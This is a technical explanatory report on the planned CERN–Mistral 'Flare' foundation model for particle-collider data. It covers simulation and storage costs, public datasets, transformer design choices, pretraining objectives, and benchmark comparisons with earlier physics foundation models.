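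Delphes's simplifications can also affect the lists. *OmniX* (2026) reports that COLLIDE-2V, a very large Delphes dataset, stores how far each track passes from the collision point without measurement error. A b-tagger trained on these values would be using more precise measurements than a real detector can provide. It is unclear how much such shortcuts harm a large model in general, and Elitez and colleagues built ColliderML partly to find out. Full simulation also has errors, but it models the signals that Delphes leaves out.

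### What a billion events would cost

Published ATLAS figures allow a rough estimate of the computing time. A core-year is one processor core working for a year.

| Step | Core-seconds per event | Core-years per billion events |
|---|---|---|
| Event generation | 15 | 490 |
| Full simulation, Run 2 software | 167 | 5,300 |
| Full simulation, Run 3 software | about 87 | 2,800 |
| Fast simulation (AtlFast3) | 32 | 1,000 |

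The generation figure comes from Bothmann and colleagues and is an average over many processes. The other rows are for top-quark pairs, which produce complex events. The Run 3 figure is based on the assumption that the 48% saving ATLAS reports for its newer software applies to the 167 seconds. Pile-up, digitisation and reconstruction would all add to the total.

Bothmann and colleagues also give prices for computing at CERN, which work out at about 27 Swiss francs per core-year. At that price, generating and fully simulating a billion events with the newer software would cost less than 100,000 francs. Ten billion would cost less than a million, compared with the 8 million francs a year that Pierini requested for CERN's AI programme.

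Storage could cost much more. Estimates in *The Muon Collider* (2025) imply about 5 megabytes for a real event at the upgraded LHC and about three times as much for a simulated one. A billion simulated events would fill about 15 petabytes. Storing them would cost about 1.5 million francs at the price Bothmann and colleagues use, roughly 100,000 francs per petabyte.

The compact files that physicists use for analysis are far smaller, because they mainly hold finished particles and jets. *The 200 Gbps Challenge* (2025) gives 2 kilobytes per event for CMS and 10 for ATLAS, so a billion events would take up 2 to 10 terabytes and fit on one large hard drive. *Contrastive Learning for Interpretable Anomaly Detection at Collider Experiments* (2026) reduces events even further, describing each with 110 numbers. The level of detail therefore affects the storage needed far more than whether there are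 one billion events or ten.

### Choosing which collisions to include

Physicists generate each process separately and decide how many events of each to include in the training set. A training set with natural proportions would be almost useless for rare processes because it would contain so few examples of them. For instance, only about one proton collision in a billion at the LHC produces a Higgs boson.

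Hsu and colleagues simulated about 3 billion events with Delphes, without pile-up, and kept the 500 million that passed their selection. They included roughly equal numbers from each combination of process and final particles, so Higgs bosons decaying to two W bosons make up about 13% of their training set. *Real-time event-level zero-shot learning at 150 ns* (2026) also uses a fairly even selection of events from COLLIDE-2V, with between 200,000 and 1.5 million for each of 53 known processes and about 50,000 for each of 52 samples of hypothetical new physics.

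Within a process, high-energy jets are far less common than low-energy ones, so ATLAS generates jets in separate ranges of transverse momentum. It also filters events before the computationally intensive detector simulation, for example to keep those with extra bottom or charm quarks. This filtering is a major reason ATLAS simulated fewer than a third of the Run 2 events it generated.

Filtering can greatly reduce the number of simulated events needed. Bothmann and colleagues describe a proposed search for dark matter in which W bosons produced together with charm quarks could imitate the signal. Matching the planned amount of real data would have taken over a billion events, more than the 373 million that ATLAS had generated. The researchers instead used 10 million events from a related sample already filtered for events with several muons, and each of these represented only about two real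 collisions.

A network trained on a balanced set of events gives probabilities that apply only to that mixture, so physicists must correct them for real data. Suppose half of the training events contain a Higgs boson, and the network gives an event a 90% chance of containing one, or odds of 9 to 1. If background events outnumber Higgs events by 1,000 to 1 in the real sample, the odds fall to 9 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.9%. The network's ranking of events can still be useful.

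### Public datasets

Most large public datasets offer either many events or detailed ones. *TPCpp-10M* (2025) introduces a detailed dataset for a single instrument, the tracking chamber of the sPHENIX experiment in the United States. Protons collide there at much lower energy than at the LHC.

| Dataset | Size | Detector simulation | What it contains | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS event generation | 12.8 billion events | none | generated particles | Bothmann and colleagues |
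| COLLIDE-2V | about 750 million events | Delphes, pile-up of 200 | reconstructed particles | *Real-time event-level zero-shot learning at 150 ns* |
| TPCpp-10M | 10 million events | Geant4 | points along particle paths in one chamber | *TPCpp-10M* |
| ColliderML, first release | 1 million events with pile-up | Geant4, pile-up of 200 | tracker hits, calorimeter cells, tracks | Elitez and colleagues |

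The ATLAS release takes up about 900 terabytes and includes some 2,000 samples of new physics, but users have to add a detector simulation themselves. COLLIDE-2V is described as a public dataset, but it may not be easy to obtain. *OmniX* reports getting it directly from its creators and warns that the million-event sample online differs from the final version.

CMS comes closest to combining size and realism. It has released more than 50,000 simulated samples with full detector simulation and pile-up, the largest of which has over 200 million events. Bothmann and colleagues also mention a set of about 300 million simulated CMS events with ordinary and top-quark jets, which complements a collection of real jets. This material would suit a jet model, but the CMS files are in formats meant for physics analysis, and researchers still need better tools to convert them for machine learning. None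 of these sources offers billions of events with every hit and its truth label.

### What remains unknown about Flare's data

CERN has not said which detector or detectors the simulated collisions will represent. ATLAS and CMS have different magnets, sensors and calorimeters, so the same particle leaves different signals in each, and a model trained on one would probably need further training for the other. ColliderML uses a virtual detector that belongs to no experiment and combines features of existing and planned ones. Several CERN physicists helped to create ColliderML, and CERN hosts the data under its name, but neither CERN nor Mistral has linked it to Flare.

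The level of detail in the training data is also unclear. Pierini's estimate is consistent with around a thousand tokens per event. That would suit lists of particles, or of tracks and clusters, better than a list of every hit in an event with 200 collisions. But CERN has not specified the number of events or what a token will be, and a model of jets would need fewer tokens per example.

The partners also have not said whether they would use existing ATLAS and CMS simulation or make their own. The existing stock is easily large enough, since the 12.8 billion events that ATLAS released are about a tenth of its generated events. The ATLAS study that trained a tagger on billions of jets already used simulation of this kind, but ATLAS has not made the training set public. If the experiments agreed to share such samples, Flare's developers would avoid most of the simulation work. They might still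 have to repeat the detector simulation for part of the set, because files made for physics analysis usually omit many of the low-level signals and truth links that a model of the whole chain would need.

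## How a single network could read a whole collision

Neither CERN nor Mistral has published a design for Flare, and CERN did not announce an input format or a training goal. The token estimate that Pierini gave Duncombe depends on the algorithm, so the algorithm probably hasn't been chosen yet.

CERN's September 2025 workshop included two different proposals, neither with a stated link to Flare. Wuchterl wanted the event-level network to start from local clusters in the detector and learn particle flow. Pierini (2025), in *federated learning for cross-experiment foundation models*, proposed starting from raw detector inputs, training without truth labels, and translating data from several detectors into a common description. Other groups have already built most of the parts that either plan would need.

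### Turning detector signals into tokens

A transformer works on a list of tokens, and each token is a row of numbers. These might be position and signal size for a hit; momentum, direction and distance from the collision point for a track; and energy and position for a cluster. The network multiplies each row by a learned matrix, which gives a longer row of fixed length called an embedding. Duckett, Van Stroud and colleagues (2026) embed each hit as 256 numbers in *Better Queries, Cheaper Attention*. In the version of their network that reads both pixels and strips, each type of sensor has its own embedding network, and the outputs then enter a shared network.

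Designers can keep the numbers continuous or convert each particle into an entry from a fixed vocabulary, as language models do with pieces of words. *From particle clouds to tokens* (Birk, Hallin and Kasieczka, 2024) describes OmniJet-α, a jet model that uses such a vocabulary. A small network compresses each particle's transverse momentum and two angles into a short code, finds the closest code in a learned table, and keeps only that entry's number. A decoder can turn the number back into an approximate momentum and direction. If the closest entry stood for 24.6 GeV, the decoded momentum of the 25 GeV pion in the invented event would be 0.4 GeV too low.

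The advantage is that the main network handles only whole numbers, so developers can reuse its design for other data. According to the review *Foundation models for high-energy physics*, the OmniJet-α design also learned to generate calorimeter showers when trained on them from scratch. In workshop slides, Mikuni prefers continuous inputs because they avoid losing information. The first version of Masked Particle Modeling, another jet model, predicted discrete tokens, but the second used continuous values throughout. Continuous inputs look safer for Flare, since b-tagging relies on small track displacements that a coarse vocabulary could blur.

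The order of the tokens must not matter, because the particles in an event have no natural order. A list of five particles can be ordered in 120 ways, and a network sensitive to order would have to learn from examples that all of them describe the same event. A transformer doesn't have this problem if it omits the position numbers that language models attach to words. Shuffling its inputs then shuffles its outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. Each token still includes its particle's coordinates, so no information about location is lost.

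Some designs do impose an order. *A Methodology for Developing Foundational Transformer Models in Collider Physics Analysis* (Abasov, Dudko and colleagues, 2025) reserves fixed places for up to 12 jets and 4 leptons (electrons, muons and their relatives), sorts each group by energy, and fills empty places with zeros. This is simple, but a small measurement error can swap the order of two jets with similar energy, and there is no room for more than 12 jets.

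Detectors don't all measure the same quantities, so a model for several experiments also has to handle missing inputs. Developers can train it to do this by hiding some input features at random. Hsu and colleagues hid 10% of the features while pretraining their event model, EveNet. Duncombe describes Flare as a model that can work across experiments, so its developers will probably need something similar.

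### From raw hits to finished particles

The level at which the network starts determines which decisions it has to accept from earlier software.

| Input | Typical number per event | What other software has already decided |
|---|---|---|
| Hits and calorimeter cells | tens of thousands or more | which signals exceed the noise thresholds |
| Tracks and clusters | over a thousand tracks at the upgraded LHC, plus clusters | which hits form a track and which cells form a cluster |
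| Particles | about 150 without pile-up, far more with it | which tracks and clusters belong together |
| Jets and leptons | about a dozen | which particles form a jet |

The figure of 150 comes from Mokhtar and colleagues, whose 5,000 simulated electron-positron collisions contained about 744,000 reconstructed particles. Their network can correct a bad link between a track and a cluster but cannot find a track that the tracking software missed. EveNet starts from finished jets, leptons and b-tagging results. It can work out which jets came from the same top quark, but it cannot re-examine the tracks inside a jet.

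Few groups have tried to build a foundation model that starts from hits and cells, which Flare would have to do to learn the whole reconstruction chain. Kagan (2026) presents masked training on several kinds of detector data as work in progress. A conference programme from Heidelberg University (2026) lists an August talk by Shreya Saha of Adelaide University on foundation models trained on the low-level signals in ColliderML, the public dataset with full detector simulation.

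Even networks that read hits often rely on an earlier selection. *Transformers for Charged Particle Track Reconstruction in High Energy Physics* (2024) introduced a design in which a separate network first removes hits that probably come from noise or very slow particles. Duckett and colleagues kept this filter. It makes the main network's work manageable, but no later task can use a good hit that the filter has removed.

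### Attention and its cost

Attention is the operation that lets tokens exchange information. For each token, the network uses three learned matrices to calculate a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another determine how strongly the second influences the first, and the value is the information that passes between them. In one formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

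Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, with one row per token. Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, so QKᵀ contains one score for every pair of tokens. The length of a query is d, and dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. Softmax turns the scores s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub>, … in each row into positive weights that add up to 1, by replacing each s<sub>j</sub> with e<sup>s<sub>j</sub></sup> and then dividing by the row's new total. The result for each token is a weighted average of all the values. A transformer repeats this in several layers.

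The difficulty is the number of pairs. An event with 150 particles has only 22,500 pairs, but one with 100,000 hits has 10 billion, and every layer has to score them all again. At two bytes per score, one set would fill 20 gigabytes. FlashAttention saves memory by working through the scores in small blocks, but the processor still has to calculate every one. *TrackFormers Part 2* (2025) therefore calls ordinary transformers impractical for complete pixel-detector events at the upgraded LHC. Conventional tracking has a similar problem, since the computation it requires grows faster than the square of the number of hits.

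If each hit attends to only 256 others, the 10 billion pairs shrink to about 26 million. Designers then have to decide which 256.

Duckett and colleagues sort the hits by azimuth, the angle around the beam, and let each hit attend to a window of 512 hits. A fast particle bends only slightly in the magnetic field, so its hits stay close together in this order. Particles are also spread fairly evenly around the beam. Sorting by the angle between a particle and the beam would work less well, because that angle depends on where along the beam the particle started, which is not yet known.

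A window is most likely to miss low-momentum particles. In a 3.8-tesla field, the azimuth of a 1 GeV particle shifts by about 5 degrees in the first 15 centimetres from the beam, and by about 35 degrees in the first metre. A window of 512 hits covers about 18 degrees if the event has 10,000 hits, but less than 2 degrees if it has 100,000. The method therefore suits a small pixel detector with filtered hits better than a whole tracker.

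Adding layers extends the reach because information can pass from one window to the next. With eight layers, as in the pixel-only version, information can travel up to 2,048 places in each direction. But the two muons from the invented Z boson are 123 degrees apart, which puts them about 34,000 places apart in a sorted list of 100,000 hits. To connect them, a network would need a second stage with far fewer tokens, such as one per track, where every token can attend to every other.

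Another approach is hashing, which sorts nearby points into the same bucket. Miao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Locality-Sensitive Hashing-Based Efficient Point Transformer with Applications in High-Energy Physics*, calculate a bucket number

h(x) = ⌊(a · x + b) / r⌋

where x is the point's position, a is a random direction, b is a random shift, r is the bucket width and the brackets mean rounding down. Points attend only to others in their bucket. In one dimension, with a = 1, b = 0 and r = 1, points at 2.9 and 3.1 land in buckets 2 and 3 although they are neighbours. With b = 0.5, both land in bucket 3. Points that are far apart can also share a bucket by accident, if they happen to line up along the chosen direction.

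Miao and colleagues reduce both errors by combining several hash functions. If a single function puts a close pair together 80% of the time and a distant pair 10% of the time, requiring two functions to agree lowers these figures to 64% and 1%. Accepting a match from any of three such rounds raises them to about 95% and 3%. *Locality-Sensitive Hashing-Based Efficient Point Transformer for Charged Particle Reconstruction* (2025) applies the method to tracking. The method relies on the assumption that each point depends mainly on its close neighbours, which is reasonable for hits on a track but not for the decay products of a heavy particle.

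Anchor-based attention handles long distances better. The network selects a small number of tokens as anchors, which all attend to one another, while every other token attends only to the anchors. With 256 anchors, 100,000 hits again require about 26 million scores. AB-UPT, a Mistral architecture for engineering simulations, uses this method. Its weakness is fine detail: Duckett and colleagues' simulated events contain about 1,100 particles that a tracker should find, so at least three-quarters of the tracks would have no anchor. Gaps between anchors matter less for air flow around a car, which varies smoothly, than for hits, because two neighbouring hits may belong to different particles.

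Graph neural networks also limit the number of pairs, by linking likely neighbours first and passing information only along those links. Duckett and colleagues call them the most mature machine-learning method for collider tracking. However, drawing the links takes time, and Miao and colleagues point out that their irregular pattern is awkward for graphics processors.

Attention may be unnecessary for a small, fixed input. *A Lightweight Foundation Model for Collider Physics with Multi-Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that uses ordinary fully connected layers instead. It needs about 3 million multiplications per event, compared with 97 million for a transformer of similar size, and came within about 2% of the transformer's results when sorting events into 20 known processes. But it reads at most 30 tracks per event, those with the highest transverse momentum,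 and an event at the upgraded LHC has over a thousand.

### Building in physical symmetries

Some properties of a collision are the same from every viewpoint. Rotating the event around the beam changes the particles' directions but not the physics. Relativity adds a less obvious symmetry, in which observers moving at different speeds measure different energies and angles but calculate the same mass. In the detector, the two invented muons have energies of 60 and 45 GeV and fly 123 degrees apart. For an observer moving with the Z boson, each has about 45.7 GeV and they fly in opposite directions. The mass formula gives 91 GeV in both cases.

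An ordinary network has to learn this from examples. Designers can instead build in Lorentz equivariance, which means that the network f satisfies f(Λx) = Λf(x), where x is the particles' momenta and Λ is any such change of viewpoint. L-GATr, a jet model, has this property and ways to relax it, because the beam and the detector single out particular directions.

Physicists disagree about whether large datasets make Lorentz-symmetric designs unnecessary. Abasov and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Lorentz-symmetric attention helped networks trained on fewer than 100,000 events but made almost no difference with more data. Their own model used ordinary attention and was trained on several million events. In 2025, however, *Foundation models for high-energy physics* described L-GATr, a Lorentz-symmetric network that also used large-scale pretraining, as the best model for jet classification.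 That ranking does not isolate the effect of the symmetry, because the competing models also differed in other ways.

The argument for relying on scale is stronger for Flare than for most physics models, because CERN and Mistral plan to train it on billions of collisions. Lorentz symmetry applies to the momenta of particles, while the positions of hits depend on the layout of a particular detector, so strict symmetry would be easier to use in the jet phase than in a network that reads hits. A less demanding compromise is to calculate quantities that are the same from every viewpoint, such as the mass of each pair of particles, and supply them as extra inputs.

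### What the network practises during pretraining

In masked prediction, the training program hides some of the particles and the network fills them in. For continuous inputs, a simple loss is

L = Σ (x<sub>i</sub> − x̂<sub>i</sub>)²

where the sum runs over the hidden values, x<sub>i</sub> is the true value and x̂<sub>i</sub> the prediction. Suppose the program hides the 12 GeV photon. The two muons have a combined momentum of about 52 GeV, and the pion and neutron on the other side have only 40 GeV. A network that has learned that momentum balances can predict about 12 GeV for the missing particle. If it predicts 10, the loss is 4.

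Abasov and colleagues hid 30% of the values. Two jet models, J-JEPA and HEP-JEPA, predict the network's internal description of the hidden part instead of the exact energies and angles. This could avoid making the network guess unpredictable details.

Next-token prediction adds the particles one at a time. OmniJet-α estimates the probability p(x<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>0</sub>, …, x<sub>i−1</sub>) of each token x<sub>i</sub>, given the tokens before it, and its loss is

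L = −Σ ln p(x<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>0</sub>, …, x<sub>i−1</sub>)

If the network gives the correct tokens of a three-particle jet probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss is about 4.6. Reducing this loss during training teaches the network which combinations of particles are common, and it can then generate new jets by drawing one token after another. The drawback is that designers have to choose an order for the particles, which have no natural order.

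A track has a natural order, from the inside of the detector outwards. *TrackFormers* (Caron et al., 2024) tested both predicting the next hit on a track and assigning all the hits in an event to tracks at once. It found the second approach practical.

Contrastive learning trains the network to give related inputs similar descriptions. For hit i, a common form of the loss is

L<sub>i</sub> = −ln ( Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>s<sub>ij</sub>/τ</sup> / Σ<sub>k</sub> e<sup>s<sub>ik</sub>/τ</sup> )

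where s<sub>ij</sub> measures how similar the descriptions of hits i and j are, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The upper sum covers hits from the same track, and the lower sum covers all other hits in the event. In *TrackFormers Part 2*, each hit receives a description of 32 numbers, and training pulls the hits of one particle together and pushes the rest away. This version needs truth labels to determine which hits belong together.

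RS3L, a jet model, uses contrastive learning differently. Its training data contain several versions of each hard collision, made by repeating the simulation of the later steps, including the shower and the detector's response. The network learns to give these versions similar descriptions, and so to ignore the random differences between them. This training requires simulation but no labels for the type of jet.

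Supervised pretraining trains the network to predict truth labels, such as the process behind an event or the full list of particles, which is the target in the learned particle flow of Mokhtar and colleagues. When the label is a category, the loss is again −ln p. A network trained on a demanding task can also learn distinctions that are not in its labels. Mokhtar and colleagues gave their backbone no information about jet flavour, yet b-jets and light jets formed visibly separate groups in its internal representations.

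Diffusion and flow matching teach a network to generate data by removing noise. Such a network can learn that a hidden particle is equally likely to have gone left or right, whereas training with a squared loss favors a prediction in the middle, where the particle never goes.

Flow matching in its simplest form mixes a true value x with random noise ε according to x<sub>t</sub> = (1 − t)x + tε, where t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). The network takes x<sub>t</sub> and t as input and predicts the velocity v = ε − x. The loss is (v − v̂)², where v̂ is the prediction. For the 12 GeV photon with noise of 2 and t = 0.25, x<sub>t</sub> is 9.5 and v is −10. Subtracting 0.25 × (−10) from 9.5 recovers 12. To generate a new particle, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps.

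EveNet uses diffusion, which follows the same principle with a different mixing rule. Hsu and colleagues first trained it without labels, raising the chance of hiding a particle from 30% to 100%. At 100%, the network generates an entire event from noise. In a second stage, they added two supervised tasks: naming the process behind the event, and generating particles that the detector cannot see, such as neutrinos. They scaled the losses to similar sizes and added them. In their tests, adding the second stage gave better results than label-free training alone.

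A mixture of this kind would suit Flare's simulated training data, but it needs labels, so it could not be used for pretraining on real collisions. *Foundation models for high-energy physics* warns that a model tailored to a short list of tasks may do worse on new ones, although nobody has yet established this. Such a weakness would matter for Flare because one of its four announced uses is searching for unexpected signals.

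### From the backbone to an answer

The output layer for a single task, or task head, can be very simple. Mokhtar and colleagues' backbone describes each particle with 2,048 numbers, which they compressed to 128. One of their heads estimates missing momentum, the part that neutrinos carry away. It uses 129 parameters to assign each particle a weight, then adds up the particles' weighted momenta.

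Mokhtar and colleagues froze the backbone and trained only what came after it. Hsu and colleagues often fine-tuned the whole network instead, but trained the backbone at only a tenth of the speed of the heads to limit how far it moved from its pretrained state. For a search that covered 121 combinations of particle masses, they froze most of the backbone, trained its last layers slowly, and inserted small trainable layers called adapters.

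Wu and colleagues compared the approaches on several tasks. The frozen backbone usually did best with very few labelled examples, because a small head has little capacity to memorise them. Fine-tuning was generally better with more examples, though a network trained from scratch often matched it when given the full training set.

Flare's users may have practical reasons to prefer a frozen backbone. CERN could run the network once per event to produce the shared description that Pierini hopes for, and physicists would have only one network to check. If every team fine-tuned its own copy, there would soon be dozens of versions, each with its own errors.

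Predicting a list of particles requires a more complicated head, because the number of particles isn't fixed in advance. The learned particle flow that Mokhtar and colleagues use matches each reconstructed particle to one input, a track for a charged particle and a cluster for a neutral one. This is efficient, but it presumably fails when two neutral particles share a cluster.

Duckett and colleagues instead use queries, which are extra tokens that each stand for a possible track. A classifier first looks for hits that could be the innermost on a track, and each of these starts a query. The queries then collect information from the hits. One head calculates which hits belong to each query, and another gives the probability that the track is real. On average there are 1,400 queries for 1,100 particles, and the second head removes most of the surplus. They chose to have a surplus because the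 network can reject a false candidate later but has difficulty recovering a track whose first hit it missed.

During training, a matching algorithm pairs the predictions with the true particles so that the order of the list does not affect the loss. Suppose the network predicts energies of 12.5 and 24 GeV, and the true energies are listed as 25 and 12 GeV. Comparing them in order gives a total error of 24.5 GeV. The training program instead uses the best pairing, which gives a total error of 1.5 GeV.

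### One event from start to finish

The invented event with the Z boson and the jet can illustrate the whole process. To keep the example small, the network starts from tracks and clusters. The scores and probabilities below are made up.

The input consists of five tokens, three for tracks and two for clusters. Each contains an energy or momentum, a direction and a number that indicates whether there are matching hits in the muon chambers. After the embedding step, the network calculates a score between every pair of tokens. These are the scores for the 40 GeV cluster, which contains energy from both the pion and the neutron:

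| Token | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| 60 GeV track with muon hits | −4 | 0.0003 |
| 45 GeV track with muon hits | −4 | 0.0003 |
| 25 GeV track | 4 | 0.964 |
| 12 GeV cluster | 0 | 0.018 |
| 40 GeV cluster itself | 0 | 0.018 |

Suppose one entry in each value is the track momentum, with zero for clusters. The weighted average is then about 24 GeV, almost all of it from the pion's track. The network adds this to the cluster's token, which now contains both the 40 GeV measured in the calorimeter and the 24 GeV from the track. A later layer can calculate the 16 GeV difference, which is a sign of a neutral hadron. The network learns this comparison from examples, whereas developers write it into conventional particle flow software.

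Suppose the network uses six queries, and the head that scores them gives probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.85 and 0.08. Dropping the last one leaves two muons, a pion, a photon and a 16 GeV neutral hadron. The training program matches the neutral hadron with the true 15 GeV neutron and records an energy error of 1 GeV. The sixth query has no true partner, so its loss is −ln(1 − 0.08), or about 0.08.

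Two more heads use the same backbone. One averages the descriptions of the three particles in the jet and assigns a probability of 0.7 that a light quark produced it, which gives a loss of 0.36. The other averages the descriptions of all five particles and assigns a probability of 0.9 that the collision produced a Z boson with a jet, which gives a loss of 0.11. The training program adds up the losses and adjusts every weight that contributed to them, including those that produced the attention scores. A mistake about the jet can therefore change how the network divides the energy of a cluster, which does not happen in today's chain of separate programs.

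Heads that share a backbone can still make inconsistent predictions, which Hsu and colleagues list among EveNet's limitations. In the invented event, one head could correctly list two muons with a combined mass of 91 GeV while another gave the highest probability to a process without a Z boson.

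## What earlier foundation models for collider physics achieved

Flare would not literally be the first foundation model for collider physics, though CERN calls it that. In 2024 Birk, Hallin and Kasieczka published OmniJet-α, which represents jets as sequences of tokens, under the subtitle "the first cross-task foundation model for particle physics". Several other groups have since called their own models foundation models.

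### In what sense Flare could be first

Most of the earlier models describe single jets. In *A Method to Simultaneously Facilitate All Jet Physics Tasks*, Mikuni and Nachman (2025) presented OmniLearn, a small network with two million parameters. They pretrained it on one dataset of simulated jets and found that it sped up or improved work on eight other datasets.

Its successor, which Bhimji, Harris and colleagues (2025) describe in *OmniLearned*, comes in three sizes, with about 3, 58 and 460 million parameters. It is a transformer that compares each particle with its ten nearest neighbours before comparing all the particles in the jet. During pretraining it learned to classify and generate jets, using just over a billion from seven public datasets. About 125 million of these are real CMS jets, which have no truth labels, so the network learned to recognise which dataset they came from.

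EveNet and NEXUS describe whole events. EveNet, by Hsu and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* two weeks after CERN and Mistral signed their statement. Unlike the others, NEXUS, by Wu and colleagues, learned only from real collisions, which ATLAS recorded in 2016. It was trained to compress 180 numbers, six for each of up to 30 tracks, into 128 and then restore the originals.

Mokhtar and colleagues showed that a network trained for particle flow already works as a foundation model. In September 2026, *Prompting Particle Physics*, by Kakati, Murnane and colleagues, introduced a model that lets users choose its input and output data types.

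| Model | Pretraining data | Starts from | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniLearn, 2 million parameters | 100 million simulated jets | particles in one jet | Mikuni and Nachman |
| OmniLearned, up to 460 million | just over 1 billion jets, mostly simulated | particles in one jet | Bhimji and colleagues |
| EveNet, about 20 million | 500 million simulated events | finished jets and leptons | Hsu and colleagues |
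| NEXUS, about 3 million | 20 million real events | up to 30 tracks | Wu and colleagues |
| Learned particle flow | 25 million simulated events | tracks and clusters | Mokhtar and colleagues |

None of the models in the table covers the whole chain from detector hits to a physics analysis. Flare could be the first, but only if it reaches its second phase, which Pierini considers uncertain.

Flare could also be the first at its scale, though its 1 to 10 trillion training tokens would be only 3 to 30 times as many as the largest ATLAS tagger used. That tagger learned from 7.7 billion jets, which contain about 43 particles each on average, according to *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026). Counting each particle as one token, that makes about 330 billion tokens, slightly more than GPT-3's training set.

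The strongest case for calling Flare "first" is its official backing. Small groups from universities and laboratories built the models in the table, while ATLAS and CMS have officially backed networks for particular steps. A general model that CERN commissions and develops with a company would be new.

### Learned particle flow against the standard algorithm

CMS has gone furthest in testing a network that takes over part of the reconstruction chain. *Full event interpretation with machine-learning-based particle-flow reconstruction in the CMS detector* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) describes a transformer with 5.1 million parameters that replaces the step linking tracks and clusters. Its developers trained and validated it on 16.5 million fully simulated events, 1.5 million of them with pile-up.

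An event with pile-up gives the network about 5,000 tracks and clusters as input. Each track is described by its momentum, direction, charge and number of hits, and each cluster by its energy, position, time and shape. The network predicts whether each input is the main trace of a particle and, if so, the particle's type, direction, momentum and energy.

The network expresses the energy as a correction to the measured value. In the invented event with the Z boson and the jet, the 25 GeV track should become a charged pion, and the 40 GeV cluster should become a 15 GeV neutron, which requires a correction of ln(15/40), or about −0.98. The network can output only one particle when two neutral particles share a cluster, because the developers merged them in the training target and kept the type of the more energetic one.

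In simulation with 55 to 75 pile-up collisions, the network measured the energies of jets between 30 and 100 GeV with 10–20% better resolution than the standard algorithm. It detected more of the neutral hadrons without producing more false detections. It also detected more of the photons and charged hadrons, but with slightly more false detections. It did somewhat worse on electrons, and misidentified some low-energy ones as charged hadrons. Its advantage for jets shrank at high energies, which the developers attribute to a shortage of energetic jets in the training data.

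In real data from 2024, CMS found the two methods comparable, with no visible gain for the network. The main test used events with two jets flying in opposite directions. Their transverse momenta should nearly balance, so the typical imbalance shows how precisely a method measures jets. This test was not well suited to finding a gain, because the trigger required one jet above 125 GeV and its partner usually has similar momentum. Most of the jets therefore lay above the range where the simulated gain was largest.

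The network's output also contained somewhat more events with large missing momentum, in both data and simulation. Physicists would have to understand this difference before using the network to search for new particles. CMS says the method needs further validation before it is used in production.

This is good evidence that a network can do the linking step at least as well as hand-written rules. Tracking, clustering and pile-up removal still run as separate programs, so CMS has not yet tested the kind of replacement that Flare's second phase would require.

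### Accuracy when labelled data are plentiful

Once a specialist network has enough labelled examples, pretraining usually adds little. The clearest comparison is in b-tagging, where Bhimji and colleagues trained their network on the same 168 million fully simulated ATLAS jets from both random and pretrained weights. The baseline is a version of GN2, the current ATLAS tagger, trained on the same public dataset. The table gives each network's rejection of unwanted jets, with thresholds set to keep 70% of b-jets.

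| Network | c-jets | Light jets | Taus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GN2 | 45.5 | 1,097 | 245 |
| 3 million parameters, from scratch | 55.7 | 1,512 | 409 |
| 3 million parameters, pretrained | 61.4 | 1,726 | 459 |
| 58 million parameters, from scratch | 63.6 | 1,772 | 494 |
| 58 million parameters, pretrained | 66.5 | 1,853 | 493 |

The best pretrained network rejects 69% more light jets than GN2, but the same network without pretraining achieves about nine-tenths of that improvement. Pretraining raises the larger network's rejection of c-jets and light jets by about 5% and does not improve its rejection of taus. It raises the smaller network's rejection by 10–14%. Most of the improvement over GN2 came from a better design and more parameters, and a specialist network can have both.

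Pretraining helped more on a standard test of jets from top quarks. At a threshold that keeps 30% of these jets, it raised the medium network's background rejection from about 1,860 to 3,210, and the large network reached about 3,490. The large network's lead over ParT, an older tagger that was also pretrained, disappears when both keep half of the top-quark jets. Its rejection is then 688, compared with 691 for ParT. Both have an overall accuracy of 94.4%.

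With enough training data, specialized models also catch up with pretrained ones on tasks that use whole events. Hsu and colleagues used EveNet to measure a quantity that shows whether the spins of two top quarks are entangled. With 1.5 million training events, the pretrained network achieved a statistical precision of 3.33%, and versions without the full pretraining reached 3.44–3.55%. NEXUS often does no better than a model trained from scratch once the full training set is available.

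The results of Mokhtar and colleagues look like an exception. Ordinary networks did better on all three tasks when they received the learned description of each particle along with the usual particle list:

- For b-tagging, with thresholds that accept 1% of the unwanted jets, the share of b-jets found rose by about 3% against light jets and 6% against c-jets.
- For jet energy, the resolution improved by about 10%.
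- For missing momentum, it improved by 15–20% at right angles to the beam.

Making the ordinary networks larger did not reproduce these gains, and more training data had stopped improving their estimates of jet energy and missing momentum. This is probably because the particle list leaves out detail. For instance, when the researchers blanked out the description of neutral particles, the tagger became worse at telling b-jets from c-jets.

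This is the most encouraging result for Flare's idea of a shared description, because more labels would not make the advantage disappear. But it comes from simulated electron-positron collisions without pile-up, which are much cleaner than those at the LHC. The ordinary network's b-tagging was also still improving at 1.8 million jets, far fewer than the billions ATLAS has used, so more training data might narrow that gap.

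### Accuracy when labelled examples are scarce

The largest gains appear in searches for rare or hypothetical processes. Hsu and colleagues score a search by

ε<sub>S</sub> / √ε<sub>B</sub>

where ε<sub>S</sub> is the fraction of signal events that a selection keeps and ε<sub>B</sub> the fraction of background events. This is roughly the factor by which the selection raises the statistical significance of a signal. Keeping 40% of the signal and 1% of the background gives a score of 4.

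One test of EveNet was a search for Higgs bosons that decay into two unknown light particles and then into four bottom quarks, a process absent from its pretraining. The pretrained network reached a significance of 4.1, compared with 1.6 for the same network trained from scratch and 1.4 for SPANet, a specialist transformer of similar size. Significance normally grows with the square root of the amount of data, so an increase from 1.4 to 4.1 is equivalent to recording about eight or nine times as many collisions, if systematic errors are negligible. With only 10,000 training events, the pretrained network reached 1.7, more than either of the other networks achieved with 300,000.

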